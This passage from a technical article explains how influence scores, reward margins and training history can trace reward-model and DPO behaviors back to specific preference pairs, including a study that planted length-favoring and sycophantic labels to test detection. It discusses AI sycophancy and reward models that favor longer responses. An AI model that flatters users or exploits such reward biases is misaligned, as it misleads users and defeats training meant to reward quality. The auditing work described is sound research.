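| Steps | w with all eight pairs | Exact change from removing one longer pair | TracIn | Influence function |
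|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.222 |
| 5 | 0.773 | −0.161 | −0.253 | −0.183 |
| 50 | 1.099 | −0.182 | −1.700 | −0.167 |

TracIn's estimate is exact after one step, 57% too large after five, and about nine times too large after fifty. Near the minimum, each longer pair still pulls w up at every step, and the shorter pairs cancel the longer pairs' combined pull. TracIn keeps adding up a pair's pulls but ignores how the other pairs' pulls would change if that pair were removed. The influence function's estimate is more than three times too large after one step but within 9% after fifty.

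A short DPO run with a low learning rate is closer to the cases at the top of the table, which favor first-order methods. But these methods still measure how much a step on the pair changed the target loss at the time, and later steps can amplify or undo that change. Xia and colleagues concede that this kind of score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning."

### Adam, warmup and LESS

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It updates the parameter using the first average divided by the square root of the second, instead of the raw gradient. A parameter whose gradients are always small can therefore move about as far as one whose gradients are large.

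LESS adapts TracIn to Adam by replacing the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make. The target gradient stays the same because the target examples never update the model. The score is the cosine similarity between the Adam update and the target gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the calculation the same way.

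Adam's running averages depend on the data already used in training, which is a problem when the aim is to choose that data. Xia and colleagues therefore first train an adapter on a random 5% of the examples for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each. They compress every gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. For someone auditing a finished model, this warmup run substitutes for the real training history, so the scores describe a short run on a small sample unless the developers kept the original checkpoints and Adam's running averages.

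To measure how much each component of LESS matters, Xia and colleagues used it to select 5% of an instruction dataset, trained Llama 2 7B on the selection and averaged the results on three benchmarks. Without the warmup, LESS scored 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection. With the warmup, it scored 47.8 using one checkpoint and 49.3 using four. The correction for Adam mattered less. In a separate comparison with warmup on the full dataset, LESS scored 50.5 with Adam updates and 49.7 with plain gradients.

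Adapting LESS to DPO mostly means changing the loss. Xiao and Aranguri first trained an adapter on 5% of the OLMo 2 preference data. They then computed Adam updates from the DPO loss of each pair and compared them with the gradients of 150 target pairs at several checkpoints. Ranking all 378,341 pairs took 128 hours on an H100 and cost about $320. In their retraining tests, this ranking did worse than one based on the model's internal activations.

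### One dataset traced through three stages

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) applied influence scores to SFT, reward modeling and DPO on the same data. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and tested Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Llama-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then ran DPO and, separately, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, from that checkpoint. PPO used a public six-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

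They tested the models before SFT, after SFT and after each kind of preference training.

| Trait | Measure | Overall change | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Agreement with biased statements | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the user asked to keep private | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
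| Ethics | Share of wrong actions not recognized as wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then further gains |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations | No clear change | None |

The stereotyping result may partly be sycophancy. The test presents a biased statement and asks whether the model agrees, and Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes models more likely to agree with whatever a user claims. They didn't test this explanation, but most of the increase came during SFT, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that sycophancy is usually well established before preference training.

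Li and colleagues used DataInf to attribute these changes to data, with a different loss for each stage: the imitation loss for SFT, the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO. Their target set paired what the model wrote before a stage with what it wrote after. DataInf works best with few parameters, but they had trained all the weights, so they first compressed the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into a small adapter. For each stage and trait, they then flipped the sign of the influence scores, divided them by the largest absolute value and took the average. A positive result means the data, on average, pushed the model toward the change they had observed.

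The 60 averages (four models, three stages and five traits) ranged from −0.020 to 0.152, and 53 were positive. For Pythia 6.9B, the average for privacy was 0.040 at the SFT stage and 0.124 at the DPO stage, which matches the finding that preference training caused most of the harm to privacy in that model. Li and colleagues treat such agreement as support for the method. They also checked the individual scores of pairs that looked harmful. In one, a user asks how to steal an identity and the chosen response recommends malware. Its ethics scores were negative, as expected for a pair that works against an improving trend.

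These checks are much weaker than a retraining test. Li and colleagues suggest deleting harmful pairs but don't report retraining without them. They also justify using DataInf on the flawed grounds that the losses are convex, when −log σ(u) is convex only in the margin u, which is a complicated function of the network's parameters. Scores from the two stages aren't strictly comparable either, because the SFT loss averages over tokens while the DPO loss compares whole responses, so length affects them differently.

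The averages also don't reveal whether a trait comes from a few comparisons or many. A small average can mean that a few examples drive most of the change, as Li and colleagues interpret it, because one very large score shrinks all the others when they are divided by it. But the average would also be 0.02 if 51% of the pairs scored +1 and 49% scored −1, with the influence spread across the entire dataset. Telling these cases apart requires the full distribution of scores.

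### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Li and colleagues looked for the data behind specific traits, whereas *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (October 2025) uses influence scores to identify which pairs make DPO work better overall. Its score is the dot product of a pair's DPO gradient with the average gradient of a target set, with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian and no correction for length. A high score means the pair helps.

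The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset graded by GPT-4. They scored the pairs against 3,000 target pairs, divided them into thirds by score, continued training on each third, and measured the results on 300 held-out pairs. The lowest-scoring third made the model worse, as expected, and only the middle third improved it steadily. With the highest-scoring third, the held-out loss fell and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. The researchers conclude that the model was overfitting, gaining very large margins on a few pairs while doing worse on many others.

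Their explanation is that preference labels are noisy, so the target set points only roughly in the right direction, and pairs that match it extremely well may be matching its errors. Pairs that the model has already learned also fall in the middle, because their factor 1 − σ(u) is close to zero. Length could contribute too, since long pairs tend to get extreme scores in either direction when gradients aren't normalized, and keeping the middle third may partly be a way of discarding them.

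Scoring 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one GPU for the Llama model. Two faster substitutes need only forward passes and together took five minutes. One is the margin u, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the target set. The margin is less stable, as its correlation with the influence score reached 0.67 in Llama-3.2-1B but fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch.

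They then kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both measures, between 52% and 64% of the data, and ran DPO on those pairs with five larger or older models, starting each from its SFT checkpoint. A language model judge compared each result with the SFT checkpoint, using a win rate that controls for length. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate was 77.6% after DPO on all the data, 74.8% on a random 64%, 84.0% on the selected 64%, and 64.3% on only the discarded pairs. Tuning the cutoffs gave the selected data an advantage over random selection, but the gap between the selected and discarded pairs is large. They also flipped up to 40% of the labels in the target set. Performance fell as the noise increased, though in many cases the selected data still beat the full dataset.

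The study claims more broadly that a pair's value depends on the model, so a pair can help one model and harm another. As evidence, it reports that selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families, and that choosing pairs by a GPT-4 score or an external reward model usually worked less well. Neither comparison involved training one model on pairs selected for another. Xia and colleagues ran that more direct test with SFT data and got mixed results. Examples selected using Llama 2 worked well for Mistral, but examples selected using the Pythia models were no better than random ones for Llama 2. For tracing traits, it is safer to compute scores on the model that has the trait, or at least on one from the same family.

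### When a reward model comes in between

A DPO score estimates a preference pair's effect on the model that people will use, while a reward-model score estimates only its effect on the reward model. By the chain rule, the pair's effect on behavior is that effect multiplied by the reward model's effect on the language model, and computing the second factor would mean differentiating through the entire reinforcement learning run.

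The missing factor can be large and variable. DPO is derived from a formula for the best possible policy under a reward r and a penalty β, which makes a response's probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If a group of pairs raises the reward model's score for a longer response by 0.2 relative to a shorter one, the odds of writing the longer one go up by a factor of 1.2 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.1 and 55 when β is 0.05, even though the influence on the reward model is the same in all three cases. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, so the number of training steps also matters.

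Reinforcement learning can also lead the language model to write responses unlike any in the preference data. Training then depends on how the reward model scores those responses, which a target set of ordinary comparisons may not reflect well. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with PPO. They couldn't apply the method to the language model directly, so they scored the pairs by their influence on the reward model, using the language model's responses as the target. This target is closer to the language model's actual behavior, but it still measures how highly the reward model scores those responses, not how far reinforcement learning shifted the language model toward them.

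Other work attributes behavior to the reinforcement learning data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) introduced I-PPO, which scores each rollout (a response the model writes during training, together with its reward). The score is the dot product of the rollout's PPO gradient with the gradient of an imitation loss on a set of human-preferred solutions. I-PPO discards rollouts with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it raised exact-match accuracy by 6 to 13 points over ordinary PPO in each of five models.

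Those scores identify which of the model's own rollouts it should learn from during a run, but not which human or AI judgments led to those rollouts' rewards. An auditor could first find the rollouts that strengthened a trait and then the preference pairs that led the reward model to score them highly, but I-PPO takes the reward model as given.

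## Can labeling errors be spotted from reward margins and training history?

A reward margin takes much less compute than an influence score because it requires no gradient. If a trained model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one, the label may be wrong. Researchers can also track how a pair's margin changes during training. Both signals take little enough compute to serve as baselines for influence scores. But neither uses a target set, so they can suggest that a pair is mislabeled but can't link it to length bias or any other trait.

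### Several margins for one pair

A single model's margin depends partly on chance, such as the order of the pairs during training. Researchers therefore train several reward models and look at the mean and standard deviation of their margins. The table gives made-up margins for four pairs under five models.

| Pair | Margins from the five models | Mean | Standard deviation | Likely explanation |
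|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9, 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.23 | Correct label |
| B | −1.9, −2.4, −1.6, −2.2, −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.28 | Wrong label |
| C | 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.14 | Two responses of about equal quality |
| D | 2.6, −1.8, 1.5, −2.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.83 | Conflicting cues |

A margin of −2.0 means that, under the model, the opposite label has an 88% chance of being right, and all five models favor the opposite label on pair B. Pairs C and D have nearly the same mean margin, so only the standard deviation distinguishes them. Every model scores the two responses in C about equally. In D, most of the models score one response much higher than the other, but which one varies by model, as might happen if one response is more accurate and the other more polite. The margins don't show whether D's label is right, so a person would have to read the pair.

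A model should score only pairs that it hasn't trained on. Training on a pair raises its margin whether or not the label is correct, and a large model that makes enough passes through the data will fit the wrong labels too. The usual solution is to train on one part of the data and score the other.

### Ten reward models on one dataset

The best-known test of margins on language data, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), did not use the split. It trained ten Llama 2 7B reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. The pairs came from Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with a tenth held out for validation. Training made only one pass through the data, which limits memorization. But because all ten models saw the same pairs, the standard deviations across them probably understate how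 much models trained on different data would disagree.

About 25% of the training pairs had a mean margin below zero, including one about how to study efficiently for a test, at −5.86. The mean was 0.0027 for a pair about planning a running routine, in which both responses only ask what the user has in mind. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the user asks for a singer's home address and the chosen response refuses.

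To check whether low margins indicate wrong labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, which none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted the pairs by mean margin and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the lowest group, 54.4% of the pairs near zero and 95.6% of the highest group. The 25% of pairs with negative margins doesn't imply a 25% error rate, because the lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set and agreement closer to zero was close to chance.

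Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six models did well, although the one trained on the highest tenth wasn't the best. Its training loss quickly fell to zero, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns.

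Exchanging the chosen and rejected responses in the two lowest tenths clearly improved the models trained on them. Soft labels also helped. With a soft label, the loss treats the recorded label as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log(1 − σ(m))

If α is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2, where σ(m) is 0.9, and a higher margin raises the loss. This limits the damage from a wrong label. It also helped with the highest tenth, by keeping the training loss from falling to zero so quickly.

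Wang and colleagues tested removing bad pairs by training on progressively larger subsets of the data. When they started with the lowest-margin pairs, they needed a large amount of good data to overcome the effect of the bad pairs. When they started with the highest-margin pairs and stopped before the bad ones, validation accuracy no longer declined late in training. They also used the reward models to train language models with PPO. Correcting or softening the suspicious labels made training more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting models considerably more harmless but only slightly more helpful.

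### What the training history adds

Dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text classifiers, records the probability a model gives to each example's assigned label after every epoch. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Examples with high confidence are easy to learn, those with high variability are ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn and often mislabeled.

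For a preference pair, the probability the model assigns to the label is σ(m), where m is the reward margin. Suppose this probability for a mislabeled pair is 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95 over five epochs. The final margin looks like that of a clean pair because the model has memorized the label. But the pair's confidence, its mean probability over the epochs, is only 0.47, compared with 0.92 for a pair with probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. Its variability, the standard deviation, is 0.31, so it falls among the ambiguous examples instead of the hard ones. After two epochs, its confidence would have been 0.18 and its variability 0.03, which would have put it among the hard examples. Early epochs are therefore more useful for finding errors.

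A related signal is forgetting, which counts how often an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified during training. A preference pair is forgotten when its margin drops from positive to negative. Mislabeled examples tend to have high counts. However, a pair checked after each epoch of a typical three-epoch preference run can be forgotten at most once, so researchers would need to check it many times within each epoch for the count to be useful.

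Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, uses held-out probabilities instead of training history. It scores each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts, and flags an example when the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. The threshold is the average probability the model gives to a label on the examples that carry it. Preference pairs need only one threshold because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If a reward model gives the recorded labels an average probability of 0.65, the method flags a pair when the opposite label gets at least 0.65, which means a margin of −0.62 or lower. A better reward model has a higher average, so the margin must be more negative for a pair to be flagged.

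### Two models that filter for each other

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, applied cartography to reward models, using the mean and variance of each pair's loss over the epochs. For a single model, the pairs with the highest loss are those with the lowest margin. They sorted pairs into a robust group with low loss, a non-robust group with high loss and low accuracy, and an ambiguous group with high variance and near-random predictions. They read the ambiguous pairs and found many that people would also struggle to decide.

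They trained reward models on half-sized subsets from each group and on the full dataset, then used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared these models' responses with SFT responses, giving the following win rates.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7% | 64.3% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Non-robust | 20.3% | 34.0% |
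| Ambiguous | 25.3% | 23.3% |

Dropping high-loss pairs therefore seems worthwhile, but a reward model that selects its own training data will discard the pairs that contradict its mistakes and become more certain of them. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model trains on the pairs on which the other has the lowest loss. Models that start with different errors are less likely to reinforce each other's mistakes. At the start of each epoch, the method also sorts the pairs by margin from easy to hard, so that neither model falls behind the other.

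To test the method, they swapped the two responses in a random 40% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. A standard reward model scored 64.4% and the paired models 74.4%. A single model that dropped its own high-loss pairs scored 67.6%, while one that kept every pair and only used the easy-to-hard order scored 71.5%. The paired models also beat the standard model without any added errors, 77.6% to 66.5%, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the added errors.

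They also measured detection with 40% of labels corrupted. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% were corrupted under the paired method, compared with 78% for a standard reward model and 40% for random selection. In a set of 100 pairs, the 40 flagged by the paired method would include about 33 of the 40 corrupted pairs and 7 uncorrupted ones. The standard model detects corrupted labels almost as well, so much of the paired method's advantage probably comes from better training rather than better detection.

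Randomly swapping labels is also an easy test. The swaps affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and the reward margin can reveal a wrong label on an obvious pair. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the margin is small whether the label is right or wrong.

### Hard pairs look like wrong ones

A correctly labeled pair can look mislabeled if it is hard to judge. For example, a programmer might ask whether some code is correct, and the chosen response might point out a subtle bug while the rejected one confidently says that the code is fine. Five small reward models might all prefer the confident answer and give margins just like those of pair B in the table. The low standard deviation wouldn't show that the label is wrong, because all five models lack the skill to spot the bug. Training history wouldn't separate the two cases either, since hard pairs and mislabeled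 pairs both have a high loss for a long time.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often difficult preference pairs in DPO are labeling errors. They needed trained models to measure difficulty, because every DPO margin is zero at the SFT checkpoint. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half, using three different splits in total. Each pair's difficulty was its average loss under the three models that hadn't trained on it.

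This measure ranks pairs much like one that takes more computation, the training step after which a held-out pair's margin stays above a threshold. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 in each of four models. Different models also learned the pairs in roughly the same order, so difficulty seems to depend at least partly on the pair itself.

Leaving out the hardest pairs improved all four models on two datasets. If those pairs had mostly been mislabeled, swapping their preferred and rejected responses should have helped too. Gao and colleagues tried this with the hardest 40% of a small, carefully curated dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They conclude that labeling errors are not the main cause of the drop.

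Relabeling all the flagged pairs reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are mislabeled, because if a fraction p are mislabeled, relabeling leaves a fraction 1 − p mislabeled. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a high error rate among the hard pairs, such as 30%. Relabeling worked for Wang and colleagues because about 84% of their lowest-margin pairs appeared to be mislabeled, as judged by GPT-4. Relabeling pairs with margins near zero would replace about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

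The results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that many high-loss pairs are labeled correctly. A reward model trained mostly on wrong labels should teach a language model to give worse responses. But the language model trained with the reward model from non-robust pairs beat the SFT responses on harmlessness more often than it lost to them (34% to 20%), though it lost more often than it won on helpfulness.

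A larger model can help distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones, because it may judge a hard pair correctly but can't correct a wrong label. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes on increasing shares of the data, from easy to hard. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the three-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion one. They interpret this as evidence that the larger model could learn from harder pairs, but the experiment can't rule out that it just tolerates more noise. For an audit, a more direct check would be to score the flagged pairs with a stronger reward model. A pair whose margin turns positive was probably hard, while one that stays strongly negative is worth reviewing by hand.

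### Should small-margin pairs be dropped?

Gao and colleagues used their finding to develop Selective DPO, which trains only on the easiest pairs, in order from easy to hard. With the easiest half of UltraFeedback, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral 7B model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Relabeling the pairs with an external reward model instead barely raised the win rates, to 13.1% and 15.9%.

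Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that throwing away the difficult pairs wastes useful data. Their margin is the gap between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses when the dataset's builders labeled it, not the reward margin. The chosen response always has the higher rating, so this gap can't be negative and can only identify close pairs, not wrong labels.

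The MixDPO paper also finds that pairs with small reward gaps are bad for DPO. When Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell as the gap narrowed. One likely reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. MixDPO therefore runs DPO on the easier pairs of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard, and then uses the 7,387 closest pairs, about 12% of the dataset, for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

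They compared it with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, starting from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for such judges' tendency to favor longer responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
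| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO clearly outperformed ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Its performance also depended heavily on the cutoff for moving pairs to supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues moved 30,653 pairs, about half of the dataset, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 3.8%, nearly the same as before any preference training.

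The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so MixDPO's gain shows that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth imitating, but not that the comparisons are informative. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of easy pairs might work just as well. The cutoff matters for tracing a trait because it changes what the model learns from the pairs as well as how many pairs there are.

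Another option is to ask annotators how strong their preferences are. The MultiPref dataset records whether each preference was slight or clear. In *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models trained on these ratings did better than those trained on random strengths. Annotators' response times were not a useful substitute for the ratings.

### How many public labels are wrong?

Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may be corrupted. Agreement between annotators gives a rough check. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 72.6% of the time, and that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and two labelers made independent errors at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which gives error rates of about 16%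 for OpenAI and 24% for Anthropic. Annotators can also disagree without either being wrong, so these are not clean estimates of labeling error.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) audited public safety datasets without training a model. They converted each text to a vector with an existing sentence encoder and found its nearest neighbors. They assumed that texts close together share a true label, which let them estimate the error rate from how often neighbors' recorded labels disagree. They then ranked the texts by how well each label matched its neighbors' labels and flagged the worst matches, up to the estimated number of errors.

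Across 11 datasets, the method flagged an average of 6.16% of labels, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in a collection of online comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. People had not fully verified the flagged labels. For the harmlessness data, Zhu and colleagues split each pair into two conversations and labeled the less harmless one harmful. If both responses are harmless and one is slightly better, the other is wrongly labeled harmful even though the comparison was right, so 15.1% isn't an error rate for comparisons.

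Estimated error rates are lower for ordinary benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* used confident learning to examine ten common datasets of images, text and audio, and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Deciding which of two chatbot responses is better is usually less clear-cut than naming the object in a photograph.

### Why a consistent bias looks clean

All of these signals find labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. If annotators usually favor longer responses, the signals flag labels that favor shorter ones and miss labels that follow the bias.

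In the eight-pair example from the influence calculation, the six pairs whose labels favor the longer response have a margin of +1.10, and the two whose labels favor the shorter response have a margin of −1.10. Suppose the two labels favoring the shorter response are correct, and two of the other six are mistakes by annotators who liked the extra words. A margin filter flags the two pairs that favor the shorter response and keeps the two mistakes. Deleting the flagged pairs leaves only labels that favor length, so the model's weight on length grows without limit.

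Training on different splits doesn't fix this, because every split has roughly the same ratio of longer to shorter pairs. Having two models filter pairs for each other doesn't fix it either, since both learn the bias before they start exchanging pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs can also be misleading. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the uncorrected reward model did better than the corrected ones on the original validation labels, but its results fluctuated on the labels from GPT-4. The original validation set contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, so fitting those errors improved the score. Relabeling with a language model helps only if that model doesn't share the bias.

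Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses and suggest bias in the data as a possible cause. In their results, the method improved Mistral's raw win rate by 16.4 points and its length-controlled win rate by 12.0. Pang and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two measures when they ran the method on Llama 3 8B. Compared with ordinary DPO, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so longer responses could account for the entire gain.

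A reward model that already favors length can't provide evidence against that preference. An auditor needs information from outside the data, such as a target set of comparisons in which the shorter response is known to be better.

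## Can influence scores find comparisons that favor length or flattery?

Min and colleagues built target sets of this kind for length bias and sycophancy. Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are bad, so they planted bad labels to measure how well influence scores work. They swapped the two responses in a small share of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data to favor longer or more sycophantic answers. Then they trained a reward model on the altered data and checked whether the altered pairs had high influence scores.

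### Planting the bad labels

Each experiment used 15,000 pairs and a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In the length experiment, the researchers took a fifth of the pairs and swapped the responses wherever the chosen one was shorter, which altered 984 pairs, or 6.56% of the data. The target set was the 2,629 pairs in which the labeler had preferred the shorter response, out of 6,121 held-out pairs with unaltered labels.

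To measure sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response from 1 to 5 and averaged the two ratings. When the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, they swapped the two, which altered about 626 pairs, or 4.17%. The target set was 171 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic.

These ratings are rough. On a sample of 100 responses, they correlated at 0.56 with two researchers' ratings, which correlated at 0.62 with each other. Since the swaps were limited to pairs with fairly close ratings, some of the planted pairs probably don't favor sycophancy.

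### What an area of 0.8 means

A common measure of a detector is the area under its ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen bad pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A random ranking has an area of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy.

Min and colleagues compared influence scores with four simpler scores. Confidence is the probability the reward model gives the recorded label, and entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors measure how far a training pair's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) are from those of the target pairs.

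| Ranking | Length: area | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: area | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

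Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are bad, and average precision averages it over all possible cutoffs. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of bad pairs in the data. Influence scores achieved about 3.6 times that value for length and 2.9 times for sycophancy.

Because bad pairs are rare, these figures are much less impressive than the areas under the curve. To catch 80% of the planted length pairs, an auditor using influence scores would also flag 33.6% of the other pairs. Of the roughly 5,500 pairs flagged, only 787, or one in seven, would be planted. To catch 80% of the planted sycophancy pairs, the auditor would flag about 7,850 pairs, more than half of the dataset. Only one in sixteen of those would be planted, compared with one in twenty-four among pairs picked at random.

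Some of the false alarms may be real labeling errors, though. The original labelers may have had the same biases, and if one of them got a pair wrong because of length, that pair counts as a false alarm unless the researchers altered it.

### Are the baselines too weak?

The researchers made every planted length pair with a longer chosen response. An auditor could therefore catch all 984 without training a model, by flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer. The area for this rule depends on how many of the unaltered pairs also favor the longer response. Among the held-out pairs the share was 57%, which gives an area of 0.69. The number of swaps in the training data implies about 67%, which gives 0.64. Either way, counting tokens would have beaten all four of the simpler scores. Influence scores still do better than counting tokens, but by much less than the gap between 0.8 and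 0.6.

Confidence and entropy were also at a disadvantage because the reward model had trained on the pairs it was scoring and neither score uses the target set. The two distance measures did use the target set, and the researchers chose the layer that worked best for each, but both still did poorly.

Influence scores beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by smaller margins. The researchers showed each model three examples, then asked which response in a pair was more helpful and honest. They flagged a pair if the model disagreed with its label, which gives a yes-or-no result for each pair instead of a ranking. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores caught 5.3% more of the planted length pairs than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the leads were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't improve its results. Both models date from 2024, and the small lead over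 GPT-4o on length may not hold against current models.

### The target set defines the fault

Min and colleagues showed how much the choice of target set matters by scoring the length data again with the opposite set, the 3,492 held-out pairs in which the labeler had preferred the longer response. The area fell from 0.800 to 0.202. An area far below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, and flipping this one would give 0.798. The scores therefore separated the planted pairs from the others about equally well with either target set, but the second set made favoring length count as desirable.

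Neither target set is right in general. Both contain human judgments, and in many of the 3,492 pairs the longer response may have won because it was better. Using only the 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response won treats length as a defect, even when the extra words are useful. Using all 6,121 held-out pairs avoids this problem. It gave a lower area than using the 2,629 alone, but the researchers say it could still detect biased pairs.

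Pushing a reward model toward brevity can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing the data by length weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize verbosity. It therefore aims only for length to make no difference when two answers are equally correct. To test this, it uses grade-school math problems, whose answers can be made shorter or longer without becoming wrong. A target set built this way could contain pairs in which a correct answer beats a wrong one, with the correct answer shorter in some pairs and longer in others. Influence scores computed from this set would be more likely to identify training comparisons that teach the reward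 model to put length above correctness.

For sycophancy, the target set depends on a rubric for whether a response flatters the user or favors the user's opinion, which doesn't cover whether the user is right. One of the 100 highest-scoring pairs in the original data shows the problem. A user asks which of two banks is older, gets an answer, and replies, "I think you are correct. I researched it online." The chosen response thanks the user warmly for checking, and the rejected one is more restrained. The chosen response may be gushing, but it is no less accurate.

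Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that makes this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. It first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched the majority label of three researchers on 275 of 299 examples. An auditor could use a grader like this to restrict the target set to pairs in which the user is wrong and the chosen response corrects them.

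### How many target examples, and from where?

A target set can be small. Min and colleagues tried different sizes and found that the area stopped rising at about 50 examples for length and 100 for sycophancy. A few people could collect that many by hand in a day or two.

The source of the examples matters more than the number. The researchers replaced the length target set with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, again choosing pairs in which the better response was shorter. The area dropped to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 for confidence, which needs no target set. HelpSteer2's prompts come from people's conversations with ChatGPT and range from a single keyword to long instructions, while the prompts in Anthropic's data are mostly simple questions. HelpSteer2's responses also come from a newer model. An auditor therefore can't use one set of concise answers for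 every dataset, because the examples have to resemble the training data. For open-ended requests, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* notes that a fully reliable set is hard to obtain.

### Relabeling the flagged pairs and training again

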